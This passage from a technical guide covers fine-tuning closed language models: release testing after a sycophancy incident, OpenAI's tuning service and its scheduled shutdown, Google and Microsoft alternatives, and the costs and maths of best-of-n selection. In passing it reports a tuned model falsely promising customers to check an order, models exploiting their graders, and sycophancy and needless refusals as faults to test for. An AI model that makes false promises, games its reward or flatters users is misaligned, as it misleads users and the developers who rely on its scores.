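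Tests that use only short prompts will miss some faults. A psychiatrist who helped evaluate GPT-5 told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it gave good specific advice but could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. If people will talk to the product about their lives, the tests should include some long conversations, with any user memory features switched on. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* is a useful example of how to compare versions. Following work with more than 170 mental health experts, it compares the August and October 2025 versions on new tests for problems such as emotional reliance.

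Testers should also use the model freely, and someone needs the authority to stop a release because of what they report. OpenAI said after the incident that it would let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. A small company can adopt a simple version of this rule. If several experienced testers independently dislike the same thing, the release waits until someone has written a test for it and run it on both models.

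After release, the developer should move users to the new model gradually and keep the previous version ready to restore. OpenAI had about 500 million weekly users and heard about the problem within two days. A company with 1,000 users may wait weeks for a useful complaint, so it needs to read a sample of conversations itself, with permission. If it finds a fault and tunes the model again, it has to repeat all the tests, because the repair can make the model worse in other ways.

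## OpenAI's fine-tuning service: adapting a model without holding its weights

OpenAI's fine-tuning service trains copies of the company's closed models on customers' data. A customer uploads a file and, once the job finishes, uses the tuned model over the internet, while the weights stay with OpenAI. Tinker's customers don't have to run GPUs either, but they can download what they have trained. OpenAI began closing its service in May 2026 and now accepts jobs only from some existing customers.

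### Three ways to tune

| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano | The same three | o4-mini |
| Training example | A conversation with a good answer | A prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer | A prompt, plus whatever the grader needs |
| Suggested amount | 50 to start (minimum 10) | Thousands to tens of thousands | Dozens to a few hundred to start (maximum 50,000) |
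| Training price | $25 per million tokens for GPT-4.1, $5 for mini | The same | $100 an hour |

If the first 50 examples bring no improvement, OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* advises customers to rethink the task or the prompt before adding more examples. For DPO, OpenAI accepts only text, and each pair can differ only in the last answer of a conversation. Customers can set β from 0 to 2. OpenAI recommends a round of SFT on the preferred answers before DPO.

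OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) works through a DPO job for an invented company that wants an enthusiastic tone in customer support. GPT-4.1 mini answered each of 500 questions twice, once instructed to be extremely friendly and once to be terse. OpenAI then trained the same model to prefer the friendly answers, using 400 of the pairs. GPT-4.1 graded the tone of answers to 50 held-out questions from 0 to 4, and the average score, 2.525 before training, rose by 0.45. At about 200 tokens a pair and two passes through the data, the training would cost less than a dollar.

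The company may not have needed to tune the model, though, because the preferred answers came from the same model with a different prompt. OpenAI didn't test whether keeping that prompt would have worked as well. The tone grader could also miss new faults. For example, when a customer asked about faster delivery, the original model replied that it depended on the store's policies. The tuned model replied that there was a good chance and promised to check the order, which it couldn't do.

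In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies the grader that sets the reward. It can be an exact match, a measure of text similarity, a Python program, or another OpenAI model with scoring instructions. In the example in OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, o4-mini answers questions about a company's security policy with a verdict and an explanation. The reward is

0.5 × verdict + 0.5 × explanation.

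The verdict scores 1 if it matches the answer key, and GPT-4o scores the explanation from 0 to 1. The final score is the average of the two, so a correct verdict with an explanation scored at 0.75 gets 0.875, and a wrong verdict with a perfect explanation gets 0.5.

A customer could approximate RLHF by describing users' preferences in the scoring instructions. But OpenAI recommends the method for tasks where independent experts reach the same answer, which rules out many questions of taste.

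A sample progress record in the same guide shows a 20-step job in which one step took 731 seconds and covered about 500 answers. At that speed, the job would take four hours and cost about $400, plus the charge for the tokens GPT-4o uses for grading. According to OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API*, customers don't pay for time in the queue, safety checks, or work lost through OpenAI's own errors. An earlier OpenAI price list halved the price of the tuned model's tokens, but not of training, for customers who shared their data with OpenAI.

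VentureBeat reported that one early customer, SafetyKit, used the method for content moderation and raised its F1 score from 86% to 90%. F1 combines the share of violations a system catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The gain is useful, but success stories from a product's launch don't show how many other customers paid and saw no improvement.

### What the customer can't see or control

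Customers start from a model that OpenAI has already tuned, and they can't access its base model. They can't continue its pre-training, inspect its weights or choose the reinforcement learning algorithm. They also can't mix in pre-training text, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, because they don't have the text or control the loss.

Customers do see average rewards, the length of the model's reasoning, and sample answers with their grades. For SFT, OpenAI also saves intermediate versions of the model from the last three passes through the data. For reinforcement fine-tuning, it keeps the three versions with the highest reward on the validation set, which is a poor choice if the model has learned to exploit the grader. Customers can pause the job early to save a version, then compare it with later ones using a different judge.

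OpenAI screens the training data automatically and tests each tuned model in 13 safety categories, such as hate and self-harm. OpenAI blocks the model if too many of its answers fail in any category. None of the categories covers sycophancy or needless refusals, so the customer still has to test for both.

### The closure

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Organizations that had never used the service could no longer join |
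| July 2, 2026 | Customers who hadn't used a tuned model in the past 60 days could no longer train |
| October 23, 2026 | Scheduled shutdown of o4-mini, GPT-4.1 nano and their tuned versions |
| January 6, 2027 | Remaining customers lose the ability to start jobs |
| January 14, 2027 | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and their tuned versions shut down |

The October date comes from OpenAI's *Deprecations*, and the other dates come from a later OpenAI schedule. A tuned model works only until OpenAI shuts down its base model, so a customer who trains GPT-4.1 on the last possible day will have about a week to use the result. Reinforcement fine-tuning supported only o4-mini, so it ended when that model did. OpenAI announced the January 14 shutdown three months ahead, although its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity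 after a shutdown.

*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the email in which OpenAI explained the decision. The company said fewer customers need fine-tuning because newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better and "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster".

Current prices support the claim about cost. OpenAI charges $0.80 per million input tokens and $3.20 per million output tokens for a tuned GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-6 Luna, the replacement OpenAI recommends, costs $0.10 and $0.50. With a 200-token prompt and a 300-token answer, the tuned model costs about $0.0011 per request. Luna costs about a third as much, even with 2,000 extra tokens of instructions in each prompt.

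It is harder to settle whether instructions can replace training. In *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a developer who tunes GPT-4.1 to play characters wrote that a prompt and retrieved documents weren't enough for a consistent personality. Another found general models too inaccurate for professional work. A customer in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* worried that they had wasted money on a tuned model, and pointed out that OpenAI had offered few models to tune. These are individual complaints without test results, but the first is plausible because a personality is easier to recognize than to describe.

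*The Cost of Overfitting the Harness* (2026) warns that models are becoming less general just as customers lose the means to adjust them, because AI companies increasingly train models to work with their own harnesses, the software that supplies a model with tools and instructions. However, Sawers quotes Laurie Voss of Arize, a company that monitors AI systems, as saying that a few companies such as Cursor now train more than ever, while most developers improve the harness instead. Both could be right, since most customers may not miss fine-tuning, while those with unusual needs have lost something that prompts don't replace.

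### Closed models that customers can still tune

Google still offers preference tuning for some Gemini models. *Preference tuning now available for Gemini 2.5 Flash models on Vertex AI* announced it for two small models, and the sample code in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using preference tuning* uses the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google suggests at least 100 to 500 examples and a β between 0.01 and 0.5. Preference loss is the only training measure Google reports, so the customer has to judge the answers separately. According to Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models*, the service accepts only text and trains a small adapter. Google bills for the prompt twice and for each of the two answers once.

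Google retires models too. In *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a customer had a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro in production that was due to shut down on June 17, 2026. The customer could not yet apply SFT to any Gemini 3 model.

Microsoft runs its own tuning service for OpenAI's models, with different terms. Its *Customize a model with fine-tuning* lists DPO for GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 family, and reinforcement fine-tuning for o4-mini. Microsoft trains with LoRA and charges by the hour while a tuned model is deployed, even if nobody uses it. Microsoft (2026) gave new customers until March 31 to start tuning these models, and promised to keep tuned versions of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini running for a year after training ends. A Microsoft schedule listed GPT-4.1 for retirement on October 14, 2026. If that date held, tuned versions can run until October 2027, nine months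 longer than at OpenAI.

In May 2026, Microsoft also made reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 generally available, but with restricted access. OpenAI will remove GPT-5 from its own service on December 11, so before building a grader for the model, a customer should ask how long Microsoft will keep it. Sawers adds that Amazon Bedrock offers managed fine-tuning of Anthropic's Claude, but doesn't specify whether Claude can be trained there on preference pairs.

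### Best-of-n selection

A developer can also apply preference data to a closed model without changing it. In best-of-n selection, the closed model writes n answers to each request, a reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. The reward model can be an open-weight model trained on the developer's comparisons, or a public one such as NVIDIA's.

Selection changes which answers users see, and the KL divergence measures by how much. Rank every answer the model might give by its score, and let u be the share that score below a particular answer. If there are no ties, selection multiplies that answer's probability by n × uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 samples must all score lower. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected answers. The average of ln u over those answers is −1/n, so

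KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Ties make the true divergence smaller, so the formula gives an upper bound. For n = 16, the bound is 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.835. Reaching a divergence of 20, the peak in the earlier example of over-optimization, would take more than a billion samples.

If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 16 answers scores 1.77 standard deviations above the model's average. No policy with the same KL divergence could gain more than √(2 × 1.835) = 1.92, so selection comes close to the maximum. The gain grows slowly with the number of answers, from 1.03 for the best of 4 to about 2.3 for the best of 64. These gains are in the reward model's scores, and selection can amplify the reward model's biases, as Shapira and colleagues found with sycophancy.

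Choosing the best of many answers has had mixed results against preference-tuned models. In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a web browser. People preferred the best of 64 answers from the SFT model to a single answer from it 68% of the time. They preferred an answer from a version trained with reinforcement learning to the SFT model's single answer 58% of the time. But making 64 attempts also gave the model more chances to find a useful web page, which wouldn't help in ordinary chat. In dialogue tests, Rafailov and colleagues found that a DPO model writing one answer did about as well as choosing the best of 128.

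The running cost is the main drawback. The estimates below assume 500-token prompts, 300-token answers and 3,000 preference pairs, with two passes for DPO and one for the reward model. They use OpenAI's prices without caching discounts and Tinker's November prices for a 9-billion-parameter reward model. They leave out the cost of the labels, which both methods need.

| Option | One-time training | 100,000 requests |
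|---|---|---|
| Tuned GPT-4.1 mini, one answer | $33 | $136 |
| GPT-6 Luna, one answer | – | $20 |
| GPT-6 Luna, best of 16 | $5 | $704 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, one answer | – | $400 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, best of 16 | $5 | $6,784 |

The tuned model becomes cheaper than picking the best of 16 answers from Luna after about 5,000 requests. More than half of Luna's $704 pays for scoring, because the reward model has to read all 16 answers. A single answer from Sol, a stronger model, costs less than that, so a developer should try it before building a selection system.

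Selection also makes users wait, because the product can't show anything until the model has finished every answer and the reward model has scored them all. Selection suits products that give a small number of valuable answers. For 1,000 business letters a month, choosing the best of 16 answers from Sol for each letter would cost about $68.

### Preference data outlasts tuned weights

OpenAI's customers will lose their tuned GPT-4.1 models in January, but they can keep the preference pairs used to train them. OpenAI's format holds a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. The format in Google Cloud's *Prepare preference tuning data for Gemini models* holds the same three items and adds a score for each answer. A short program can convert one format to the other, or to the format an open-source library expects.

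The pairs also cost far more than the training run. By the earlier estimate, 3,000 usable human comparisons cost about $25,800, while the DPO job in the table costs $33. If another suitable model accepts the data, a developer who loses the weights has to pay for a similar job and repeat the tests. If none does, the developer can still train a reward model on the pairs and use it for selection.

Old preference pairs lose some value as models improve, although NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 reward model still helped the later Llama 3.3. A developer who changes models can start with the old pairs, then pay for a few hundred comparisons of the new model's answers to check whether the old preferences still hold.

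The tests and graders need the same care. OpenAI scheduled its Evals dashboard, where many customers kept their tests, to shut down on November 30, 2026. The GPT-4o version that OpenAI's example grader uses to score explanations will shut down on January 14. Its replacement may score the same answers differently, so developers should keep a fixed set of human-graded answers to check each new grader.
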